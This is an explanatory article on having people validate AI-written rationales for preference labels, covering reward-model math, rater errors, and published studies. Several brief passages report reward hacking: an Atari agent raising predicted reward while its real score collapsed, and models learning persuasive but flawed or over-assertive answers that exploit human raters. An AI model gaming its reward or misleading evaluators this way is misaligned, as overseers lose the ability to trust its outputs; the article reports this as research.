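# Human validation of AI-written rationales in preference data

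## Why ask a person to check a model's reasons for a preference?

Developers train language models partly on human judgements. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one, and many such labels together train the model towards the kind of response raters prefer. In human validation of rationales, a model first writes a rationale, which gives reasons why one response is better, and the rater then accepts, rejects, chooses or edits it. Developers hope that people can check a stated reason more reliably than they can compare two long answers unaided, and that the checked reason is worth keeping alongside the label.

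*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025) includes two answers to a question about the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Both are two paragraphs long and have the same confident, encyclopaedic tone. The published answers disagree about the number of storeys, but this example changes the disagreement to the tower's completion date. Response A says 1272, and Response B correctly says 1372. The rationale writer (the model that proposes the reason) claims that Response B is better because Response A gets the completion date wrong.

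A rater who compares the answers directly never sees that claim. Response A alone contains more than a dozen checkable statements, including the architect, the year work began, the planned height, the angle of the lean and the number of visitors a year. Response B has about as many, most of them different, and nothing marks the wrong date. The rater can look up everything, which takes a long time, check a few facts and risk missing the error, or choose whichever answer reads better.

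Validating the claim takes less work. The rater finds one sentence in Response A, looks up one year and sees that Response B has it right. The rater must still judge whether a century's error about the completion date matters much in an answer about architectural inspiration, and whether Response B contains a worse mistake that the rationale leaves out. An encyclopaedia can't settle that judgement, and a rater could easily skip it because the claim was correct.

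### From labels to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label for the better one. Raters often answer on a graded scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that training usually reduces this to a plain choice. The label is also only relative, so when both responses are wrong, it marks the less bad one.

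The usual method of training a model from such pairs goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used Atari games and simulated robots rather than text. Contractors compared two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to respond. The researchers used these choices to fit a reward model, which scores clips so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the agent to earn higher scores, while new comparisons kept correcting the reward model. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to language models, using a reward model that scores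 whole written responses.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives Response A, the misdated answer, 0.5 and Response B, the correct one, 2.0. The difference is −1.5, and σ(−1.5) is about 0.18, so the model predicts about an 18% chance that a rater would pick Response A. Equal scores would give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

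During fitting, the reward model's loss on each label is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that label. The loss is about 0.20 if the rater picks Response B, and about 1.70 if the rater misses the wrong date and picks Response A. The size of the gradient on the score difference is one minus the same probability, so the labels the model considered least likely change the scores most, whether or not they are correct. Here the gradient is 0.18 for a label favoring B and 0.82 for one favoring A, so the mistaken label moves the scores about four and a half times as much as the correct one would have.

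Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice from rising above 95%. This accounts for lapses in attention but not for raters who regularly favour the more confident answer, because the reward model can't distinguish errors that consistently lean one way from a preference. The next stage of training then strongly reinforces behaviour that exploits the reward model's errors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari example in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher predicted scores while its real game score collapsed.

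### What raters miss, and what a label leaves out

Errors are harder to spot in eight sentences of plausible history than in a two-second clip. The Pisa pair comes from a test of how well people spot them. Findeis and colleagues had a model write two answers to each of 100 factual prompts, then planted one to three wrong numbers, names or dates in one answer of each pair, changing the style as little as they could. Three human annotators judged the whole set and called 18% of the pairs ties. When they did choose, they picked the unaltered answer 76.83% of the time (guessing would have scored 50%), so nearly a quarter of their choices favoured the answer with the planted errors. The annotators were not experts, and the unaltered answer was only probably the more accurate one, since it may have contained errors that nobody noticed.

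In the same study, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, agreed with the key 63% of the time when the researchers simply asked it for the better text. Agreement was 81% when it also received web search results on each fact, and 78% with a more elaborate prompt and no search. This suggests that checking claims one by one may help, but that the search results account for only part of the improvement.

Technical responses take longer to review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced contractors took a median of around fifty minutes per example to review model-written code. Writing a review takes more work than picking a winner, so this figure is only loosely comparable to Christiano's three to five seconds, but it gives an idea of how much the work has changed since people judged clips at a glance.

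When raters can't check an answer, they seem to judge it by how it is written. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive and how complex model outputs were and found that assertiveness distorted people's judgements of the errors in them. Raters also preferred the more assertive outputs, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factuality and inconsistency. The paper has preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive. If so, this is the bad case from the previous section, a systematic error that more labels from the same raters would only reinforce.

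Even a careful rater's label leaves out the reason for the choice. Suppose the rater catches the wrong year and marks Response B as better. The reward model receives only the two texts and a "B". That label is consistent with a preference for the correct date, but it is equally consistent with a preference for answers that name a second possible architect, or for the longer text. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists what a reward model has to compress into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, plus the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used. The model may learn the right feature from enough varied pairs, but it may not if the correct answers also tend to be longer.

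Finding out afterwards why annotators preferred an output can require new comparisons. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preference judgements with scoring against a list of criteria, contains outputs of deliberately graded quality, and the better ones are also mostly longer. A preference for the better output could therefore be a preference for length. To assess that, the researchers regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, and brought annotators back for 300 more comparisons. A reason recorded at the time of the judgement would at least identify the feature behind the preference, provided it was the true reason.

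People could write down their reasons themselves. Lambert counts written feedback among the richer signals, but adds that it is harder to collect and that developers don't use it much. Having a model write the reasons avoids this difficulty, because people then judge a reason instead of composing one. The usefulness of the data then depends on how well they judge.

### Where the idea came from

Leike and colleagues set out the general plan in 2018, before language models could write useful reviews. They assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For tasks that are too hard for an unaided person to evaluate, they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train one agent on the simpler task of helping with the evaluation, use it to judge a more capable agent, and repeat the process. The paper's example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading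 a whole novel for each training signal is impractical, so assistant agents, trained by the same method, summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace character development.

Leike and colleagues also concede that evaluating an answer is not easier than producing it when there are very few possible answers, as with yes-or-no questions. This exception closely fits preference labels, since a verdict (the model's own statement of which response is better) is that kind of answer. If a model outputs only "B", a person can check it only by doing the whole comparison again. Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation as well, since "the evaluation of an explanation is typically easier than producing it". That is roughly the case for validating rationales, though it depends heavily on the word "typically", and the paper doesn't test the claim.

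Two of their worries also apply here. When people split an evaluation into parts, the parts have to cover everything, because training can push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, a rationale that mentions only the date leaves the rest of the Pisa answers unexamined. They also left open whether small errors in an assistant would accumulate into larger ones in the model it helps to train.

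The first sizeable experiment with language models came in 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to write critiques that point out faults in a single response. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* reports that raters who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. The paper traces the idea to recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and debate, all proposed in 2018. It illustrates their shared assumption with software, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. It also raises the concern that a model whose output nobody checks carefully may learn to produce answers that look good but have flaws that exploit human biases. An assistant that can detect such flaws but can't explain them is of little use against this.

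Later work applied the same structure to other tasks. McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, which writes critiques of code. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters a fact-checking assistant, an approach they called "rater assistance". Both projects help people judge one output at a time, whereas a rationale for a preference must also justify ranking one response above another.

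### Accuracy, truth and training value

Claims that this kind of help "works" can mean three different things, and the Pisa item is enough to pull them apart.

One is the rater's accuracy, the share of items on which the recorded judgement matches a trusted answer. The 76.83% above is an example. Researchers get the trusted answers either by planting errors or by paying for especially careful labels.

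Whether a rationale is true is a separate question from whether the label is right. Suppose Response A does misdate the completion, but Response B has the wrong architect and the wrong height. A rater who confirms the stated reason has made no factual mistake, yet the label "B" is still wrong. Now suppose the rationale writer objects to Response A's starting year of 1173, which is correct, and overlooks the completion date, which is wrong. A rater who approves this rationale records the right label for a false reason. An accuracy score counts that as a success, but the dataset now contains a false statement that a human approved. In McAleese and colleagues' evaluation, contractors rated separately whether a critique caught the known bug and whether it included invented bugs, because one critique can do both.

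Another measure of the data's value is how much a model improves by training on it. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee this improvement. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters judged single sentences correctly 75.1% of the time, and the model did so 87.7% of the time. Raters who copied the model's verdicts would gain more than twelve points of accuracy, but the developer could have gotten the same labels from the model without hiring anyone.

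The value of preference data also depends on factors outside the rater's control. Lambert stresses that the data help most when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, and perfectly accurate judgements of another model's output may do less good. He calls a reward model's accuracy a "proxy for a proxy", since developers train it to predict labels but want a better final model. Rater accuracy is an even less direct measure of that final model's quality. The direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their data include validated rationales, and compare the results. Neither the flaw counts in Saunders and colleagues' experiment nor the accuracy figures in Jain and colleagues' come from such a comparison.

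## How is a rationale proposed, checked and recorded?

A team first decides what to give the AI that writes the rationale. The AI needs the prompt and both responses. The team may add search results, the labelling guidelines, a description of the user, or the label if someone has already chosen the better response. For the Pisa pair, suppose the AI receives the question, the two answers and an encyclopaedia article. It writes, "Response B is better because Response A dates the tower's completion to 1272, when the correct year is 1372."

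The team then decides how much of this to show the rater, who needs at least the prompt, both responses and the rationale. Including the line of the article that gives the year would save the rater from looking it up. The rationale also contains a verdict, "Response B is better", so reading it reveals which response the model picked. To avoid this, the team can cut the rationale down to the two dates, or ask for the rater's own preference before showing the model's verdict or rationale.

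After that the rater acts, and the team stores the result. A careful record would include the rationale exactly as the model wrote it, the material the model was given, the rater's action, the rater's own label and the order of events. Some datasets keep much less. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, store the prompt, the chosen response, the rejected response and a rationale. Those four fields alone don't show whether the rationale came before or after the label, or whether a person ever read it.

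### Before or after the label

Write z for the label, r for the rationale, and s for the prompt with its two responses. The probability of ending up with a particular label and rationale can be split in two ways:

P(r, z | s) = P(r | s) × P(z | r, s) = P(z | s) × P(r | z, s)

The middle expression describes writing a reason and then using it to choose, while the right-hand expression describes choosing and then explaining the choice. The two are mathematically equal, but they become different procedures when a team gives the two steps to different parties. If a human chooses the label and a model then explains it, the model's task is to find reasons for whatever label it receives.

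Just and colleagues follow this label-first order, prompting an off-the-shelf model to explain why the chosen response in an existing preference pair is better. Their method doesn't include a human check of the explanation. Suppose the original rater missed the wrong date and chose Response A. The model would then be asked to explain why Response A is better, and might answer, perhaps correctly, that it is more concise. A rater who accepted that rationale would leave the wrong label in place, with a reason recorded in support of it.

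Models can quite easily write a good rationale for an answer they are given. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, questions with their correct answers and asked it to explain the answers. When GPT-3 had to find the answers itself, it got only 50.8% of the commonsense questions right, and 46% of the items in a second task about what follows from a sentence. Yet raters scored its explanations about equally well whether or not it would have found the answer. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model would have reached the same answer on its own. Every answer in this test was correct, so it isn't direct evidence about explanations of wrong labels.

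When a model labels preference data without humans, it usually gives its reasoning before its choice. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models trained on a model's labels instead of people's. In its conventional baseline, a labelling model reasons step by step about a pair of responses and then picks one. It labels each pair in two rounds to guard against position bias (favouring a response because of where it appears). The reward model then trains on the labels, and no person reads the reasoning. Lin and colleagues also had a model label pairs of summaries that people had already labelled with a confidence rating, and the model was less accurate on the pairs where people had been least sure. Some of that drop may come from the human labels used to score the model, which are presumably less reliable on those pairs too. Either way, a human check on the reasoning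 would be most useful on these pairs, and also hardest to do well.

A team can also request a rationale for preferring each response. If it does so before anyone has chosen, the rater might read that Response A is shorter and Response B has the right date, and would have to weigh those reasons against each other. This takes more reading and can make a lopsided pair look evenly matched.

In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train models to reproduce the preferences of people in five countries. Rationales for both the chosen and rejected responses are written after the person has made the choice. The rationale writer sees the person's demographic details, the question, a response, and whether the person chose or rejected it. It writes four to six steps of reasoning under each of five psychological or cultural theories, such as personality traits or moral foundations. Dey and colleagues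 describe the results as plausible explanations, not as findings about what the person was thinking.

### Accepting or rejecting

In the simplest form of validation, the rater reads the rationale and answers yes or no. If the rater said yes for the Pisa pair, the record would contain the sentence about 1272 and the word "accepted". A rejection would be harder to interpret, because the rater might have thought that the date was right, that it didn't matter, or that Response A was better anyway.

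Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this form on a large scale, using explanations of answers rather than preferences. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each item, and three crowdworkers separately judged whether each explanation was acceptable, giving roughly 19,000 judgements for each of the two tasks. All three workers accepted GPT-3's default explanation for 46.3% of the commonsense test questions and 31.5% of the sentence items. At least one of the five explanations was accepted by all three workers for 79.5% and 51.2% of items, respectively.

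Wiegreffe and colleagues told workers to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed with it, and hid the alternatives. In pilots, the researchers had found it hard not to mark down an explanation when they disagreed with the answer it supported. A rating of "acceptable" therefore meant only that the explanation was a good one for the given answer. If a team gave its preference raters the same instruction, it would learn whether the reason was a good one for preferring Response B, but not whether Response B was actually better.

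This form of checking is cheap. A worker took 35 to 39 seconds to give yes-or-no judgments on a set of five explanations, or under eight seconds each, and earned $0.20. Three workers judged each set, which brought the pay to $0.60 per set. The explanations were single sentences about everyday facts, and workers didn't have to look up details such as when a tower was finished.

Validators' typical mistake is to accept a rationale because it reads well. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' data, acceptance had a rank correlation of 0.31 with whether workers found the explanation grammatical, 0.17 with whether they found it factual, and 0.05 with whether they found it added anything new. All three correlations are weak, but ideally acceptance would correlate more strongly with factuality than with grammar.

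The researchers also trained smaller models on the yes-or-no judgements to pick the best of the five explanations automatically. On the commonsense questions, the best model picked a unanimously accepted explanation 59.9% of the time, against 30.6% for a random pick. A version that saw only the explanation, without the question or the answer, did so 47.3% of the time, so more than half of the improvement over chance could come from the wording alone. A model that never saw the question couldn't check whether the explanation fitted it, though good wording may go along with good reasoning.

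GPT-3 is an old model, and rationales from a current one would probably be accepted more often. The workers' habits seem more likely than the acceptance rate to stay the same, and they matter more as the writing improves, because bad grammar no longer reveals a weak rationale.

### Choosing among several

Here the writer proposes several rationales and the rater picks one. For the Pisa pair, the candidates might be that Response A gives the wrong completion date, that it gives the wrong date for the start of work, and that Response B is more thorough. A careful rater picks the first. The record then contains the chosen rationale and the two rejected ones, including the false claim that Response A gets the start date wrong.

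Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, used a version of this to compare two models' rationales for known correct answers. Three annotators judged which rationale made sense on its own, which supported the answer, and which they preferred overall. They could also answer "both" or "none". Without the "none" option, a rater who faced two bad rationales would have to endorse one of them.

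Choosing between rationales isn't obviously faster than accepting or rejecting them. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, picking the better of two explanations took about 30 seconds, nearly as long as giving a yes or no to each of five explanations.

Offering a rater several candidate rationales also makes it more likely that a false one is accepted. On the commonsense questions, GPT-3's four extra explanations were individually worse than its default one. All three workers accepted only 25.1% of the extra explanations, compared with 46.3% of the default ones. If acceptances were independent and equally likely on every question, the chance of at least one of the five being accepted would be 1 − 0.537 × 0.749⁴, or about 83%. The observed figure was 79.5%, so repeated tries could explain most of the rise from 46.3%. That rise is welcome when the explanations are good, but if a rater accepts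 one in ten plausible false rationales, at least one of five independent false rationales would be accepted on 41% of items.

The candidate rationales may also share a blind spot or all argue for the same response, a failure that is harder to see in the record. If the three Pisa rationales all criticise Response A or praise Response B, picking the best of them won't uncover a mistake in Response B.

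### Judging claim by claim

The Pisa rationale looks like a single reason, but the rater has at least four things to judge:

- Response A dates the completion to 1272.
- Response B dates it to 1372.
- The correct year is 1372.
- The difference is enough to make Response B the better answer overall.

Only the last item requires a judgement about the whole pair. The record has a separate mark for each item, so a later reader can see which items a rejected rationale failed.

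Wiegreffe and colleagues did something similar in a separate part of their study, but they asked about qualities of an explanation instead of individual claims, so their figures for time and pay are only a rough guide. Workers first saw the explanation alone and judged whether it was true and grammatical. They then saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added new information, whether that information was relevant, and whether there was enough of it. This took about a minute per explanation, roughly eight times as long as a bare yes or no, and paid $0.25.

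Claim-by-claim checking typically fails when a team judges a rationale by how many of its claims are marked true. A rationale whose three claims are all true looks fully validated, but the list of claims covers only what the writer chose to mention. The claim about overall importance is also the easiest to leave off the list, because no source can confirm it.

### Editing

A rater who edits the rationale changes it until it is right. For the Pisa pair, the rater might rewrite it as "Response B is slightly better because Response A dates the completion a century too early, though this matters little to a question about architectural inspiration." The record should keep the text before and after the edit. Comparing the two versions shows what the rater thought was wrong, which here is the weight given to the error, not the claim that the date is wrong.

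*HelpSteer3* (2025), a collection of human feedback and edits, shows how much labour editing can take, although its annotators edited responses and not rationales. More than 7,000 people took part. Annotators first wrote feedback on how helpful each response was. The team then combined the feedback for each task and sent it to separate pools of annotators, who rewrote the responses to address it. A team could edit rationales in the same way, with one person finding the faults and another fixing them.

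Editing a rationale probably takes more effort than any of the other forms, because the rater has to both check the text and write. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked workers to judge explanations partly to avoid the effort of writing them. In a typical failure, the rater tidies the wording without checking the claim, and the result looks like human work. An unchanged rationale is just as ambiguous, because the rater may have checked everything or nothing.

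### Why a true reason may not settle the preference

Whichever form a team uses, a rater can correctly approve every factual claim and still have good grounds to prefer the other response.

A rationale's claims may be true but irrelevant. If the rationale had objected to Response A's figure for annual visitors, the objection might be correct but have almost nothing to do with architectural inspiration. Wiegreffe and colleagues' ratings show that this is common. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-3's explanations averaged close to 1 for being factual, but they averaged only 0.5 on the commonsense questions and −0.1 on the sentence items for whether their new information supported the answer.

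The claims in a rationale may also be true and relevant but outweighed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give their annotators an example about who won football's Euro 2024. One response says Spain won on 13 July in Munich, and the other says England won on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won on 14 July in Berlin, so the first response contains two mistakes and the second only one. Under the guidelines, the first response still ranks higher because the user asked who won. A rationale that favoured the second response for its correct date and place would make two true and relevant claims but support the wrong label.

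The difference between two scores can be pictured as a sum, with one term for each way the responses differ. Validating a rationale confirms that one term is real, but not how large it is. In the earlier case where Response B also has the wrong architect, the date might lower Response A's score by 1.5 points and the architect might lower Response B's by 2, so Response A would win by half a point.

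The practical remedy is to ask for the preference separately, so that a rater can accept a reason favoring Response B and still choose Response A. If the interface automatically records acceptance as a preference for Response B, the dataset will contain preferences that raters never expressed.

### What annotators did in published datasets

Annotators wrote the reasons in Wang and colleagues' dataset themselves. The guidelines allowed them to check facts with a search engine but banned them from copying AI-generated text. Three to five annotators independently judged each of the 40,476 pairs of responses. Each annotator rated both responses on five scales, then ranked them, and then wrote 10 to 50 words to justify the ranking. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or declare neither valid.

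The team then filtered the data heavily. It dropped every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response, kept only the three scores that agreed most for each remaining pair, and excluded pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points. Agreement on the remaining scores was very high, at 0.89 on a statistic that penalises large disagreements more heavily, but this does not show whether annotators agreed on the reasons for their scores.

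The justifications give some indication of what annotators cared about. About half contain words related to correctness, and about half contain words related to clarity and relevance. Nearly a third (31.2%) mention length or detail, although under the guidelines length should usually not affect the ranking. Some of these may be complaints about missing information, since the count includes words such as "detailed" and "comprehensive". The guidelines also require annotators to leave out the links they used for fact-checking, so anyone who wants to confirm a justification has to repeat the search.

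Dey and colleagues had two annotators who knew the five theories rate model-written rationales for a small sample of 50 preference instances, ten from each country. Each instance had six rationales for the chosen answer and six for the rejected one (one for each theory and one generic), so each annotator gave 600 ratings. The scale ran from 1, for a rationale that ignored or misapplied its theory, to 5, for one that applied it accurately and in detail to the person described.

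Their agreement averaged 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators would give matching ratings 30% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.66 means they matched about 76% of the time. Kappa was lowest for human values, at 0.61, and highest for moral foundations, at 0.71.

Dey and colleagues count this as substantial agreement, which is respectable for such a subjective task. But kappa measures only whether the annotators agreed, and they could have agreed that many rationales were shallow. The account of the validation gives no average rating. The scale also measures how well a rationale applies its theory, so a rationale could earn a 5 without being the reason the person had for choosing. Only the people who made the choices could have confirmed their reasons, and the validation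 did not involve them. The sample was also small. Even if all 50 instances came from the 582,675 pairs in the training data, the annotators saw the rationales for about one pair in 12,000.

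## What can a validated rationale add to a bare preference?

A model may learn nothing from a true and relevant rationale that a rater has approved, if everything in it already follows from the pair and the label. Information theory can measure what a new record adds to those a learner already has.

Its basic quantity is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

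H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has only 0.29 bits, since the result is seldom a surprise.

Mutual information, I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x | y), is the drop in entropy about x from learning y. H(x | y) is the average uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows y. Conditional mutual information, I(x; y | w), is the same drop for someone who already knows w. A copy of a label has as much mutual information with the rater's opinion as the original does, but its conditional mutual information is zero for someone who already has the original.

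A recorded judgement is informative to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about what the learner is meant to learn, such as which response is better or what this rater values. A figure for informativeness means little unless the report states what is to be learned and what information the learner already has. A human judgement can be informative on its own but add much less when the learner already has the model's verdict.

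A two-way label carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. The reward model in the earlier Pisa example gave Response B an 82% chance of being preferred, so for that model the label could carry about 0.68 bits on average. A rating on a five-point scale could carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, before training reduces it to a choice between the two responses.

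### One label, several possible raters

Even that one bit is a ceiling, and most of it may have nothing to do with what the rater values. Suppose a rater's score for a response is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × length + w₃ × tone

Response B has the right date, so it scores 1 for correctness and Response A scores 0. Suppose B is also a little longer, so it scores 1 for length and A scores 0, while their tone is the same. Three equally likely raters each put a weight of 2 on a different feature and 0 on the others. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater who cares about correctness and the one who cares about length each pick B with probability σ(2), or 88%. The rater who cares about tone picks B half the time because the responses don't differ in tone.

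| What the rater cares about | Before the label | After the label "B" | After the rater also picks the date as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 33% | 39% | 73% |
| Length | 33% | 39% | 10% |
| Tone | 33% | 22% | 17% |
| Remaining entropy | 1.58 bits | 1.54 bits | 1.10 bits |

In this made-up case, the label removes only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the rater, and the reason removes 0.44. Correctness and length are still tied after the label, and the reason breaks the tie. It doesn't rule out the other raters completely, because the last column is calculated on the assumption that people sometimes name the wrong feature.

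Real raters mix these concerns. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, describes two patients for whom the same attributes of a medical answer are relevant but who weight them differently. It also describes a user who wants technical jargon while studying for an exam but might not want it at other times. Weights learned from one question may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the rater is the same and gave an honest reason.

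### Asking people which feature mattered

The last column of the table uses a formula from Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. They wanted an autonomous car to learn a passenger's preferred driving style, so they showed people two simulated drives, asked which was better, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. The chance that a person names feature f is

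P(f | w) = exp(β w_f |Δ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ |Δᵢ|)

where Δ_f is the difference between the two options on that feature and w_f is the weight the person gives it. β is how reliably the person picks the feature that contributed most (the table above sets it to 1). The learner starts with a probability for every candidate set of weights, multiplies each by the probability of the person's answer under those weights, and rescales so that they sum to one. With seven driving features, the extra question could carry up to log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits.

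Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with the feature question. The researchers fitted a reward to each set of answers and had the students compare the resulting drives in ten new situations. The students chose the drive based on the feature-question reward 74% of the time.

In a pilot by Basu and colleagues, people's comparisons were far more consistent when the feature question came with them. The reliability figure for comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which means that for two drives half a point apart in reward, people would pick the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. The reasons may not account for all of this improvement. Basu and colleagues point out that their algorithm chose pairs differing in only a few features when it planned to ask for a reason, which may have made those comparisons easier. The participants, however, thought that the feature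 questions helped them compare.

People don't always know why they prefer something. In simulations, estimates of how much weight users gave each feature improved when users could skip the question of which feature mattered most if several mattered about equally. Teams that collect validated rationales could also let people skip the question of why, since a forced reason is partly noise. Surprisingly, the estimates got much worse when the algorithm tried to anticipate skips while choosing its questions. The researchers suspect that their rule for choosing questions was the cause.

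*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what people leave out. If someone choosing between two mushrooms mentions only colour and shape, the method treats weight as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new training pairs by swapping the two mushrooms' weights and keeping the label. Each mushroom has six features, so if a person mentions only one, the other five can be swapped in any combination, which gives up to 31 extra pairs from one judgement. If all six matter, there is nothing to swap. This fits the results, in which the advantage over plain comparisons was largest when only one feature mattered.

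The method also worked when GPT-4 picked out the features mentioned in real people's written descriptions of their flight preferences. The study with live raters was small, with 36 people split into groups of 12 for each type of question. The researchers gave them a reward function to work from, so the experiment tested whether people can communicate a preference, and they may be worse at identifying their own. Raters who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took significantly longer than those who gave plain labels. Raters who did all that and also wrote a description did not take significantly longer than the plain-label group, which is hard to explain except by the small size of the groups.

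There is a problem with carrying this idea over to model-written rationales. Peng and colleagues can read something into silence because the person decides what to mention. When a model writes the rationale, the model decides. A rater who accepts "Response A gets the completion date wrong" hasn't said that length was irrelevant, and may never have thought about it. Creating pairs with the lengths swapped would attribute to the rater an opinion that nobody asked for. (It would also be awkward in practice, since swapping a quality of a text is much harder than swapping the weight of a mushroom.)

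A more recent experiment directly tests whether reasons help a reward model learn which of two features a preference depends on when the labels fit both, as with correctness and length. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot arm that should handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task the larger cube always had the same colour, and at test time the researchers swapped the colours. A reward model trained on labels from two tasks got 60% of the colour-swapped pairs right when the task was picking up a cube. Accuracy was 82% when each label came with the reason "the cube is larger".

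Results depended heavily on how the learner used the reason. The successful method splits the reward model's internal representation of each clip into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part that contains everything else. The first part is then trained to account for the preference, and the second to score both clips equally. A simpler method, which added the reason as another thing to predict, reached only 62%. When the researchers trained on four tasks, the successful method did slightly worse than labels alone on pulling a cube (86% against 91%).

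Accuracy on the picking task was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. But the same reason applied to every pair in this experiment, so the learner may not have needed so many examples of it. Paying raters for fewer reasons may not work as well when the reasons differ. A program also generated the labels and reasons, so the reasons were never wrong. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive.

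### The limit on what a model's text can add

In the cube experiment, the reasons came from the same source as the preferences. A rationale writer usually has no such access. Write v for the rater's values, and keep s, z and r for the prompt with its responses, the label and the rationale. If the writer sees only s and z, its text depends on those and on chance. Take two raters with quite different values who both marked Response B as better. The writer would have the same chance of producing any given rationale for either of them, so the rationale can't help anyone tell them apart:

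I(v; r | s, z) = 0

Now let the rater respond with some action a, such as accepting the rationale. The information in the text and the action together splits into two terms:

I(v; r, a | s, z) = I(v; r | s, z) + I(v; a | s, z, r)

The first term on the right is zero, so any new information about the rater comes from the action. The amount can't exceed the action's entropy, which limits how much each form of validation can add.

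Accepting or rejecting a rationale adds at most one bit to the bare preference. If raters accept 95% of rationales, the maximum falls to about 0.29 bits, the weighted average of 0.07 bits of surprise for each acceptance and 4.3 for each rejection. Choosing among k rationales adds at most log₂ k bits, which is 1.58 for three rationales and 2.32 for five. If raters can also reject them all, the maximum is log₂(k + 1). Judging the four Pisa claims separately could add up to four bits, but three of the claims are about dates, so judgments of them would reveal little about anyone's values. An edit could add far more, because a rater could write so many different things.

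These are upper limits, and careless raters will fall far below them. A rater who accepts or rejects by tossing a coin produces a full bit of entropy but no information about their values.

Making a rationale longer or more thoughtful doesn't remove the limit. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model two responses, says that "an arbitrary person" preferred one of them, and asks what background knowledge would explain the preference. The model can reason step by step and make a sensible guess about people in general, but it can't know which person this was. Dey and colleagues give the rationale writer the rater's demographic details, which lets the text reflect something about the rater. But a learner that has the same details again gains nothing in principle from the text.

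Just and colleagues also use conditional mutual information, and their measure can seem to contradict this. It is I(z; r | s), the information that the rationale gives a learner about the label beyond the prompt and responses. A rationale written to explain the label "B" will normally make it obvious that the label was "B", so by this measure it can carry as much as a full bit just by repeating the label. The measure is useful for studying how models learn to predict labels, but a high value doesn't mean that the rationale contains anything new about the rater.

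### Why the text may help anyway

The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so in the information-theoretic sense, anyone who has the number already has the factors. It still helps to be told that they are 89 and 97. Mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to extract an answer, and the zero above rests on the assumption that the learner can do all of that work and knows everything the writer knows.

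Actual reward models can lack knowledge and examples. A small one may not have learned when the tower was finished, so a rationale that gives the year supplies a fact about the world, though not about the rater. A learner with few examples also has many features to choose from, and a rationale can point it to the plausible ones. Just and colleagues prove that rationales can reduce the amount of data a learner needs, under assumptions about how closely the text is related to the label.

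In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) come close to measuring the text's contribution separately from that of the person's response to it. They had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs of moral dilemmas or films, then condense those reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy and respect for tradition for the dilemmas, or humour and suspense for the films. A separate model turned each option into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers located each dimension as a direction in that space. About 450 people in each domain then made 20 choices, and the researchers predicted choices they had held back.

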